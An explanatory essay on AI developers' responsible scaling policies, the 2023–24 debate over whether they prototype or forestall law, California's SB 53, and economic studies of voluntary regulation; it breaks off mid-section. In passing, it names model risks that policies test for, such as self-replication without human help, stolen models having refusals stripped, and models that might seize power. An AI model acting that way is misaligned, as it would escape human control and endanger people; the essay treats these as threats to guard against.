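# Responsible scaling policies as models for AI law, and the charge that they forestall it

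## What scaling policies are, and two claims about their effect on law

A scaling policy is a document in which an AI developer states how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. "Scaling" means making models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first scaling policy in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Other developers later published their own policies, mostly under different titles. The policies cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them.

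Companies adopted the first scaling policies voluntarily. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since adopted rules that resemble parts of them. Writing a voluntary practice into binding law in this way is called codification. Supporters see the policies as a trial run for those rules. Critics think the policies gave companies a way to shape the rules or delay them.

### The parts of a scaling policy

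METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer names the level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or making them more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the core of his company's version as an "if-then" structure in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He said that if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place. Such a promise is called an if-then commitment.

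Version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. Its treatment of biological weapons is a good example of how such a commitment works in practice, because some parts were still missing.

A scaling policy starts from a threat, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon and cause mass harm. Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

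The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the commitment takes effect. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not keep it below the threshold. Anthropic counted any ability that further training or better prompting could bring out for less than 1% of the model's original training cost, because someone who stole the model could remove the refusals for that amount.

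Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed for the tests to flag a model a sixfold increase in effective compute before the model became dangerous. The tests for biological weapons were not yet finished. Anthropic was still developing them with outside experts, and it conceded that people disagreed about which threats to test for and how. A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had already set the threshold for this as success on half of a set of sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours.

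The required safeguards came in two groups. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to have security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone inside or outside the company used the model, leading experts would have to spend dozens of hours per subject trying and failing to extract information that would significantly help with a catastrophic attack.

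The last element is the stop condition, which forbids training or releasing a model until the required safeguards are in place. If a model triggered a test before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious and the model was far from the danger level, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close, training would stay paused. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic itself would make each of these judgements, including whether a test had been too cautious.

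Later versions made the wording more precise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets the comparable threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

METR's 2023 description also includes accountability. Outsiders should be able to check that a developer keeps its commitments, and a developer should not change its policy in a rushed or opaque way. The strongest form of checking is a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines whether a developer follows its policy or meets a standard. Anthropic's first policy mentioned external audits only in a tentative sketch of what the next level, ASL-4, might require.

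### How the policies spread

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) reports that the UK government asked developers to outline their scaling policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. OpenAI then published its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these two companies and Anthropic already had detailed policies when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The quoted wording is from AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul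 Summit 2024* (2024).

Four more companies had signed by December 2025, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists only twelve companies with a published policy. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM, Mistral and Samsung, are not among them. Not every published policy contained an if-then commitment. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy had none of the three. A law that only requires developers to follow industry practice could therefore mean several different things.

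### The two claims

The first claim is that scaling policies let developers test mechanisms that law can then adopt. METR hoped in 2023 that developers would try out tests and safeguards, settle many practical details and train people whom regulators could later hire. Amodei called the policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He wanted governments to take the best elements of several policies and build testing and auditing regimes from them, rather than copy Anthropic's text into statute.

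Anthropic's testing schedule is a small example of what "testing" can mean here. In the schedule's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic (2026) reports both lapses in its record of changes to the policy, and says it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A legislator setting a testing schedule could learn from that, but could learn much less from a stop condition that no model has ever triggered.

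The policies could also help a law pass in a simpler way. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company that publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors provides evidence against the objection that such commitments are impractical or premature. This is true even if the thresholds are poor, because the evidence only shows that companies can make such commitments.

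The second claim has two forms, which people often confuse. The weak form is that scaling policies steer the content of law towards what developers already do, and the strong form is that they prevent or delay law. The strong form draws on a suspicion of self-regulation that is older than the policies. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), for example, describes many self-regulatory efforts as attempts to ward off direct government regulation. Some critics applied that suspicion to scaling policies almost at once. *Taking control* (2023), written for the UK summit, rejects the policies as inadequate against the risk of human extinction, partly because they leave companies in charge of managing that risk.

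The first claim and the weak form of the second can both be true of the same clause in a law. Suppose that developers publish capability thresholds and learn how to use them, and a legislature then requires every large developer to have some. The practice has become law, as the supporters hoped, but the law requires something the leading developers were already doing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's statute in terms that suit both camps: much of it codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, and so levels the playing field without creating entirely new duties.

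The two camps disagree about whether the legislature would otherwise have asked for more. METR expected in 2023 that outsiders would "likely seek higher safety standards than developers have imposed on themselves". If laws go beyond the policies, the policies served as a minimum, and the case for the weak form is poor. If law after law requires no more than the policies do, critics have a better case, though not a complete one, because a legislature may stop there for other reasons, such as limited expertise or a wish to spare smaller firms.

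The strong form of the second claim is harder to reconcile with the first, but both could be true at different times. A government could put off legislating for two years because of the policies, then take the text of its law from them.

### Two distinctions

Voluntary action forestalls a law when it prevents, delays or weakens the law by making it seem less needed. The strong form always counts as forestalling. The weak form counts only if the law would otherwise have been stricter, because a law can resemble company practice without having been weakened by it.

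Federal preemption is the rule by which US federal law displaces state law on the same matter. A company that adopts a policy first can forestall a state law, which ordinary English might also call "preempting" it, but only the federal government can preempt a state law in the legal sense. This generally requires an act of Congress, despite an executive order of December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). States can displace local rules in the same way. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, displaces city and county rules dating from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill digest reproduced by Plural Policy (2025).

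The other distinction is between disclosure duties and substantive duties. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report something, whatever its content. A substantive duty requires it to reach a stated level of safety or to refrain from a stated act. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks a company cannot contain would be a substantive duty if a statute included it. A requirement that a company publish its thresholds is a disclosure duty, which the company can satisfy even if its thresholds are very high.

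A provision of SB 53 falls between the two. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the statute's name for its risk policy. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, but it chooses where the thresholds lie. A year earlier, *From Principles to Rules* had recommended a similar legal requirement to have a scaling policy, one that would stay rather abstract at first. An abstract requirement suits a young science, but it also leaves much of the policy's content to the companies.

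### How to test the claims against a law

Five questions help to sort out what happened in a given jurisdiction.

**Did the policies come before the legal text, and do the two match?** METR's 2025 comparison sets clauses from SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, beside the matching parts of company policies. The thresholds are clearly similar. The Code is more exacting than SB 53, since it calls for measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. But similar texts can have a shared source. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its policy drew on METR's framework and also on "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US, and METR's page from the same month cites a press release in which a California state senator already discussed responsible scaling. Ideas may have passed from governments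 to companies and back. A match on a detail peculiar to the policies is therefore stronger evidence of their influence than a match on a general duty to assess risk, which almost any safety law would contain.

The legislative findings in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) are unusually direct evidence that the legislature knew of the companies' policies and used them as a reason to act. They state that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them report consistently and sufficiently. In this instance, that counts against the strong form of the charge that such policies forestall law. It does not prove that any particular clause came from a company's document.

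**How did developers act when a bill required more than their policies?** A company gives up little by supporting a bill that requires roughly what it already does, and the bill may even burden its rivals. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic among the supporters, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed, and three other business associations as opposed unless the bill was amended. Anthropic's support fits both claims, so it does little to help decide between them. A bill with stop conditions or mandatory audits is a better test. A developer that supports such a bill, or offers workable changes to it, acts as though its policy were a prototype for law. A developer that cites its own policy as a reason to reject the bill gives direct evidence that it is trying to forestall law, whether or not it succeeds.

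A statute removes some of a company's freedom to change its own scaling policy. Anthropic can amend its policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. The first version also allowed for a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from 1.0 to 3.4, and the longer testing interval shows that a revision can relax a commitment for defensible reasons. It is therefore important to find out how much of this freedom a statute removes. If a company must have a framework but may rewrite it at will, it can still choose a lax one. Penalties also matter, as does whether anyone outside the company can see that it has broken a rule.

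The strong form depends on what would probably have happened without the policies. This is also the hardest question to answer, because laws that were never passed leave few documents. The best evidence would be a legislator or minister who dropped or postponed a proposal and gave the policies as the reason. Bills that were under way before the policies existed are also useful evidence, as are other industries in which companies adopted voluntary codes. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quotes the bill author's office, which traces the bill's background to an expert group that the governor set up in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. California thus had a reason to legislate that did not depend on the companies' documents. It is much less certain that the state would have settled on published frameworks if none had already existed.

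## The argument over scaling policies in 2023 and 2024

Researchers and campaigners began to argue about scaling policies within weeks of Anthropic publishing its first one, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites popular with people who work on AI safety. Leading figures on both sides thought that advanced AI might kill everyone, and that a well-enforced worldwide halt would be safer than carrying on. They disagreed about whether a company's promise to halt under stated conditions would bring strict law closer or push it further away.

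### The case for the policies

A developer that adopts a scaling policy promises safeguards against abilities that its models do not yet have. Amodei explained why at the UK summit in November 2023. He said that the general pace of progress is predictable because it follows the growth in computing power, but that nobody can predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new model might suddenly sprout a rocket boost. A developer therefore has to test often and decide beforehand how it will respond to a bad result.

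Such a promise could also win support both from people who fear a catastrophe soon and from people who think one is remote. METR argued that if the tests are accurate, development will stop where dangerous abilities appear and continue where the worries were overblown. METR conceded that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR frame the idea, built a political strategy on this breadth of appeal. He worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, the world would pause at once and also stop building the most useful AI hardware. But he doubted that a campaign for a pause would achieve that. It might produce a ban in a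 few countries, or an executive order that the next administration would cancel, and progress might then resume faster than before. He thought far more people could agree that some test result would justify a pause, and he expected such a broad coalition to make well-designed law easier to pass. He also thought that good regulation was hard to design, so someone should make a rough first attempt and learn from its faults.

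Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the design of scaling policies, said explicitly that companies' own policies would not be enough, because some developers would probably never adopt one and nobody would adequately oversee those that did. He also thought the public should demand more safety than a company would choose for itself. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately, and that the policies would help it do so by showing legislators what companies already do and by making serious precautions seem legitimate. He would have had significant reservations about the policies if he had expected them to make regulation harder. He admitted that he was no expert on this and was relying partly on his impression of what people with more policy experience believed.

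In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, addressed people who wanted a pause instead. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should press developers and governments to adopt that condition. He wanted governments to make scaling policies mandatory for every developer, ideally on stricter terms than the companies' own. He also thought companies would accept strict terms more readily if the terms applied only to future models, because they would be giving up possible profits rather than present ones.

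A commenter on Hubinger's post defended the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. The commenter argued that a company that pauses "until" it believes its model is safe still faces the competition that made it hurry, so it has a motive to avoid pausing and to resume early. Outside limits could be stricter, because a regulator could require a developer to show that a larger model was safe before building it. Hubinger also wanted regulation, so the two differed mainly on whether company policies were a sensible place to start.

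In October 2024, after a year of working under its own scaling policy, Anthropic developed the case for such policies into a legislative proposal. *The case for targeted regulation* urges governments to act within eighteen months and sets out three elements of an effective law.

The first is transparency. Developers would have to publish a scaling policy describing their capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models. The law would also need some way to verify these statements. Anthropic acknowledged that the public and lawmakers could not check whether any company followed its policy.

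Publication alone does not rule out weak safeguards, so the second element is an incentive for better practice. Anthropic listed several ways to provide one and said it was unsure which was best. A regulator might name the threats a policy must address and leave the details to the companies, or it might set standards that every policy must meet. It might also compare the policies and hold a company accountable if its policy fell obviously below the best practice of the others.

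The third element is simplicity. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", partly because it feared that people would associate preventing catastrophes with burdensome or illogical rules. It preferred a federal law, which could preempt state laws, with state laws as a backstop. It described California's vetoed SB 1047 as imperfect but positive overall.

Transparency of this kind is a disclosure duty. The second element could become a substantive duty, but only if a legislature chose one of the stricter options, none of which Anthropic committed itself to. None of the three elements mentions a stop condition. Yet Anthropic had called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. Anthropic therefore explicitly asked legislators to copy less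 than it had promised to do itself.

### Objections to the quality of the policies

A bad scaling policy does not necessarily forestall a law and might even provoke one, while an excellent policy might persuade legislators to leave the matter to the companies. Complaints about quality instead concern any flaws that a law would inherit if it copied the policies.

Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international standards bodies, made the most detailed complaint. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c 2023), he compared the policies with ordinary practice in dangerous industries, where an operator first states how much risk it will accept, measured by the likelihood and severity of harm. The operator then searches systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates how likely each one is, and makes changes until the risk falls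 below the stated limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical core damage frequency of one in 10,000 years.

Campos found no stated risk tolerance in the documents from METR and Anthropic. One of METR's examples of a dangerous ability was guiding most people with a life sciences degree through making a biological weapon. He asked whether it would be acceptable if a model could do this for only a tenth of them, a question nobody can answer without a stated tolerance. Anthropic had also called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the real world, and Campos pointed out that the word could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If a model did survive this way, outsiders could not tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

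Supporters could only partly answer this. Christiano agreed that the tests were very rough, but he put the probability that Anthropic's threshold was low enough to take effect before an irreversible catastrophe at well above 90%. This was a personal estimate, and Anthropic's policy contained no calculation to support it. Hubinger, replying directly to Campos, conceded that the existing policies were insufficient but did not think that anyone's view of them depended on this.

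The complaint stems from a disagreement about the burden of proof. Campos acknowledged that engineers can put a number on nuclear risk because they understand reactors, and that nobody understands large AI models nearly as well. He saw that ignorance as a reason not to go ahead. Karnofsky, answering another critic, argued instead that requiring a developer to rule out every remote path to disaster before training a larger model would amount to an immediate pause, because nobody would know how to do it. Neither man disputed that the science was immature, but they differed on what a developer may do in the meantime. A legislature has to settle that question whether or not it borrows from the policies.

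Campos next objected to an exception that METR had suggested. It would let a developer continue past its own limits if it thought that less careful rivals posed an unacceptable danger and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and argued that it destroys the commitment, because every developer thinks of itself as the responsible one. METR suggested the exception because cautious companies might otherwise slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. A developer using it would also have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its scaling was no longer safe. Campos doubted that this would deter anyone, since the situation would arise only if the state had already failed to act. Karnofsky has since said that scaling policies were never meant as promises to pause regardless of what rivals did. A law that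 binds every developer would remove much of the reason for the exception, at least within one country.

Critics also doubted that the stop condition in Anthropic's first policy would ever cause a real pause. The company already knew how to implement the required security measures, so it could complete them and continue. Defenders replied that the company would have to stop if a model reached ASL-3 before the measures were ready. Both points are sound, because the condition set a deadline for security work and would have caused a long pause only if that work had fallen far behind.

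The name was the easiest point for supporters to concede. "Responsible scaling" implies that scaling will continue, and Campos proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. The phrase was nearly a contradiction to readers who accepted the premise of *Taking control* that the risk of extinction comes from scaling itself. Christiano thought it reasonable to complain that a company imposing a 1% risk of extinction is not being responsible, and Karnofsky also leaned towards a different name.

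### Objections to their effect on law

Remmelt Ellen, who wanted to stop companies from scaling further, called the policies "safety-washing", meaning that they gave an impression of safety without providing it. He argued that Anthropic had invented its own framework instead of using established, more comprehensive methods of risk management. If companies then persuaded governments to enforce that framework, rules that the companies had designed for themselves would become law. Ellen called this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. He also thought the policies distracted governments from harms that were already increasing.

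Supporters replied that publishing a policy makes a company easier to criticise. Christiano expected published policies to give outsiders something definite to argue about, and he invited critics to use any flaws they found as grounds for stricter legal requirements. *On the UK Summit* (2023) similarly argues that once the biggest developers had published their policies, outsiders could compare them and ask governments to "fix issues or enshrine progress". This reply answers the charge of concealment better than the charge of capture, because a government that enshrines the best company policy has still taken its standard from a company.

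Critics had more success with a complaint about what supporters were telling policymakers. ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) originally presented the policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. Its summary mentioned that regulation might follow, but did not warn that voluntary commitments would fall short. On 26 October 2023, METR revised the page, removing the phrase about a middle ground from the summary and adding that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and that METR did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". METR explained in a footnote that readers had worried the page could be misread as saying that scaling policies were a good substitute for regulation, or that conditional pauses were as good as an immediate pause that could be reliably achieved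 worldwide.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture made the same complaint more personally in *Lying is cowardice not strategy* (2023). They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed that AI progress should already have stopped, but endorsed scaling policies much more loudly than they voiced that belief. They called this lying and one of the biggest obstacles to their own work with people outside the field. According to a comment quoted in *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a halt becomes much less likely if most people with influence over policy do not realise that experts would ideally want one.

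One reader replied to *Lying is cowardice not strategy* that he would want standards like scaling policies even if he ran the United States, because strong international coordination was lacking. He thought well-implemented policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them. Another reply was that people can recommend a middle ground without implying that nothing better exists. The charge does not fit Karnofsky well either, since he had publicly said he preferred a global pause. It applied more strongly to METR's original summary, which readers could easily have taken as a recommendation to policymakers.

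Akash Wasil, another critic, made the objection closest to the charge that scaling policies forestall law. He argued that a government may be willing to act on AI only for a short time. He thought the UK government was looking for something substantial to show voters. If companies offered it a mild measure, ministers could claim to have done the responsible thing, and the country might end up worse off than if experts had united behind a stronger demand. He also thought that more of the skilled people working on company policies and tests should have been campaigning for law.

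Karnofsky disputed both halves of this. He said that only a handful of people had been designing conditional pauses and that most of them would otherwise have worked on testing models, so campaigners had lost few recruits. On political attention, he thought supporters of stronger law should accept an improvement, say publicly that it was insufficient, and keep arguing. He expected coalitions to become harder to build if everyone opposed partial progress for fear that others would settle for it. Hubinger added that people who win one change look more capable of winning the next, so influence is not a fixed stock that runs down with use. These replies rest on general views about politics. Neither man offered an example of a government that had adopted voluntary AI rules and then legislated, though by 2023 there had hardly been time for any government to do both.

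Before the summit, Control AI, a campaign group formed in October 2023, took the dispute from the forums to the streets of London with a truck whose slogan described responsible scaling as having no checks, limits or control. Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims that the group reversed an expected endorsement of scaling policies, that the prime minister refused to use the term even when asked, and that the summit's communiqué did not endorse the policies. The group offers no evidence that its campaign caused any of this. The campaign may have affected what ministers called the policies, but it did not stop governments from encouraging them. The UK government had asked developers for their policies under its own label, "responsible capability scaling", and the Seoul commitments followed six months after the summit.

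### What each side predicted

METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months. Three had published detailed policies by May 2024, roughly the number METR had hoped for. It is less clear that the policies were strong, because critics found much missing from the first one. METR also expected outsiders to seek stricter standards than the companies' own. That prediction can be tested only against the laws themselves.

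Hubinger went further and described how company policies could become law. He offered this as one way things could go well, but said he did not expect it to happen by default. Developers would commit themselves first, and governments would then use the existing system "as a basis to enact hard regulation". He argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies follow a safety standard and the rest ignore it, because the remedy is obvious. For models that might be able to seize power, a later law would require developers to prove that they understood how the models worked.

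The first half of that path is weak evidence for either side, because the critics also expected law to copy company practice. The second half is a better test. In his reply to Campos, Hubinger argued that an early law based on scaling policies would make better laws easier to pass later, and that chances to legislate would come in quick succession as AI became more important to the economy. Campos thought there would be too little time to revise a weak law before the danger became serious. Hubinger's view gains support if legislatures that pass a modest law soon return to strengthen it, and Campos's view gains support if they treat the matter as closed.

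Campos also predicted that companies would "push hard" for weak rules, arguing that pausing was unrealistic and would harm innovation or a country's position in the international race. He thought policymakers would probably accept these rules, because the difference between a weak policy and a strong one lay in details that the companies had not quantified, and because the weak one appeared to offer safety without hindering progress. If a company asked for measurable risk limits or backed a legal duty to stop, that would be evidence against his prediction.

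Karnofsky acknowledged that governments might refrain from regulating because of the policies, or might write them into law and go no further. He thought the risk fairly low. If there was strong political support for rules well beyond what companies wanted, he expected legislators to treat any industry-backed scheme as a minimum. Without such support, he thought a voluntary standard with conditional pauses would be much better than nothing.

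This prediction is hard to refute, because whenever a law goes no further than the policies, the prediction's defenders can say that political support was missing. A fair test needs separate evidence of support, and polls supply some. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a poll by Control AI and the polling company YouGov in which 60% of British respondents endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. But respondents give up nothing by endorsing a ban, and a poll does not oblige any legislator to act. A stronger test would be a bill that had the votes to pass and then lost its strictest provisions after developers objected. If the developers had cited their own policies in objecting, Karnofsky's division into two cases would no longer explain the result, because the bill would have had political support and the policies would have helped to weaken it.

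## What studies of other industries find about voluntary rules and later law

People who argued about scaling policies in 2023 offered little evidence on whether voluntary rules help or hinder later law. By then, economists and political scientists had studied the question in other industries for more than twenty years, mostly in connection with pollution. Some modeled why a company would restrain itself to avoid a law, and others surveyed the people who might otherwise demand one.

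### Why a company might do just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how a company can avoid a law by voluntarily giving people less than the law would. In the paper's model, citizens have to spend resources to win a law. If a company already provides part of what they want, the rest may not be worth the resources.

The reasoning comes from the economics of competition, in which an established company keeps a rival out of its market by making entry less profitable. Here, citizens are deciding whether to enter politics, and the company keeps them out by making them better off.

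As an invented example, suppose a law is worth 10 to citizens, and a campaign that is certain to win it would cost them 6. They would gain 4 overall, so they campaign. But if the company first takes a voluntary step worth 4.1 to them, the law would add only 5.9, which is less than the campaign would cost, so they don't campaign. They end up with 4.1 instead of 4, slightly better off than if they had won the law, because they avoid the cost of campaigning. The company also gains, as long as the step costs it less than the law would have.

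In general, if the law is worth B and the campaign costs C, the company must offer slightly more than B − C. The better citizens are at organising, the more it has to offer. The company would need a step worth just over 7 if the campaign cost 3, but just over 1 if it cost 9.

Maxwell and his co-authors tested the prediction that companies do more voluntarily when the threat of a law grows. Using membership of conservation groups as an indirect measure of that threat, they found that rising membership led American firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. Lyon mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that firms may also make such cuts to save money, since pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production. But savings alone would not explain why releases fell as membership grew. The test indicates that companies respond to the threat of a law, but it does not address the other half of the theory,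 which is whether their response ever stopped a law from passing.

The citizens in the example are also better off only if the company keeps its promise. Suppose the benefits arrive evenly over ten years, so that the law would give citizens 1 a year and the voluntary step gives them 0.41. If the company withdraws the step after five years, they have received 2.05. A law would be worth 5 over the remaining five years, which is less than the cost of a campaign, so they don't campaign and get nothing more. If the company withdrew the step early enough, a campaign would be worthwhile, but the citizens would still have done better to campaign at the start.

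| What happens (invented numbers) | Citizens' gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Citizens win the law at the start | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| The company keeps the step for ten years | 10 × 0.41 = 4.1 |
| The company withdraws it after two years, and citizens then win the law | 0.82 + 8 − 6 = 2.82 |
| The company withdraws it after five years, and citizens do not campaign | 5 × 0.41 = 2.05 |

Citizens who foresaw either withdrawal would campaign for the law at once. The company therefore forestalls the law only if people believe its promise will last, and this harms them only if the promise is later withdrawn. A law can therefore be valuable even if it only requires a company to keep doing what it already does. This is a practical concern with scaling policies, since Anthropic substantially revised its own in 2026.

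Voluntary action can also weaken a campaign without ending it. In *A Rent-Seeking Model of Voluntary Overcompliance*, a polluting firm and an environmental group compete for political influence. The firm makes a small concession beforehand, so the group has less to gain and lobbies less. Society benefits from the concession in this model, but would benefit more from a larger one. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* takes time into account and concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

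### Whether promises reduce support for a law

In all of these models, people who want a law lose some of their interest in it once a company acts. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on three groups that demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. (The title uses "preempt" in the everyday sense, for what is here called forestalling.)

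In Malhotra (2019), researchers first asked people whether they supported a strict rule, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary alternative and asked again. In a demanding version of the alternative, companies would use containers with at least 70% recycled content, and in a modest version only 30%. The researchers also varied whether all companies or only half took part.

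Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. Malhotra illustrates this with simulated contests between supporters and opponents of regulation. Without any voluntary action, supporters won 68% of the contests. They won 4% when all companies made the demanding promise and 16% when all made the modest one. When only some companies took part, even a demanding promise made little difference. These percentages do not measure how many respondents changed their minds.

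It is unclear how many companies must join before support for a law falls. In a working paper with the same title, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported that support fell "only when nearly all companies" in an industry joined. The published article says that the effect was strongest when all of them did. This matters for Hubinger's prediction that governments would find it easy to legislate once 80% of AI companies followed a safety standard. An experiment that compares only 50% with 100% participation cannot show whether people would react to 80% as they do to 50%, and still want a law for the remaining companies, or as they do to 100%, in which case many would think the problem solved.

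The results also suggest that critics may have worried about the wrong document. A strict policy from Anthropic alone should do little to reduce demand for a law. The Seoul commitments asked less of each company but covered far more companies, so they are closer to the kind of promise that reduced this demand in the experiments. However, several signatories had still not published a policy by December 2025, and a legislator who knew this might be less easily satisfied.

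The effect would probably be smaller outside a survey. Respondents reacted immediately to a hypothetical promise, but in real politics campaigners would have time to point out its weaknesses, and a company might break it. Respondents were also asked twice, with a description of voluntary action in between, so they may have guessed the answer the researchers were looking for. And an official who expresses less support for a rule in a survey might still vote for it.

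### When voluntary action brings on a law

A voluntary step can also make a law more likely by convincing a government that the law would be affordable. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, works out when a company would want this.

In his model, two companies use a dirty method of production. A cleaner method is more expensive, but one company, the leader, can use it more cheaply than its rival. Both companies know what the clean method costs. The government does not, and thinks it is probably too expensive to require. The leader then adopts the clean method voluntarily, and the government concludes that it is affordable and requires it by law. The leader's costs may rise, but its rival's rise more, so the leader takes some of the rival's business.

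The leader cannot achieve this just by announcing that the clean method is cheap. The government would have no reason to believe the announcement, because the leader would profit from the law even if the method were expensive. The leader has to do something it would be less willing to do if the method were expensive.

In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the clean method costs the rival 0.25 more per unit than it costs the leader. Without a law, his formulas give each company a profit of about 0.11 per period. If the clean method costs the leader nothing extra, the law raises the leader's profit to about 0.17 and cuts the rival's to about 0.03. If the method costs the leader 0.125 per unit, the law still raises its profit, to about 0.14, so the leader may be tempted to bluff by using the clean method alone in the first period. It would give up about 0.05 in that period to earn about 0.03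 more in the second, which is profitable only if the second period is long enough to count at least 1.65 times as much as the first. In that case the government can no longer be sure of the leader's costs from its action, and may pass a law that does more harm than good.

Denicolò himself calls the conditions for this restrictive. The leader must gain from a law that also raises its own costs, and must care enough about later profits to make the early sacrifice. The government must have enough doubts that it wouldn't legislate without the signal, and the law must be one that is worth having only if compliance is cheap.

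The oil company Arco came close to acting as the leader in California. In 1992 the state introduced gasoline rules that threatened to raise refining costs substantially. The industry association strongly opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them, whereas a company that wanted to forestall regulation would have preferred no new rules.

We cannot tell from the order of events which theory is right. Denicolò points out that companies often exceed existing rules shortly before governments tighten them, as his theory predicts. Someone who thinks voluntary rules forestall law can answer that the companies tried to prevent the new rules and failed, or that the rules would otherwise have been stricter. A critic of scaling policies can give the same two answers whenever a state passes an AI law.

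Anthropic's support for SB 53, which several business associations opposed, resembles Arco's position. Denicolò's explanation would apply only if the law cost Anthropic's rivals more than it cost Anthropic, and if Anthropic had shown the government something about the cost of compliance. A promise to pause under conditions that have never arisen costs a company little, so it reveals little about how expensive a pause would be. Spending on safeguards, such as security against the theft of a model's weights, is better evidence.

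### Responsible Care and the problem of checking

In both kinds of model, the company actually takes the voluntary step. Outsiders could check whether members of the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme performed better than other companies.

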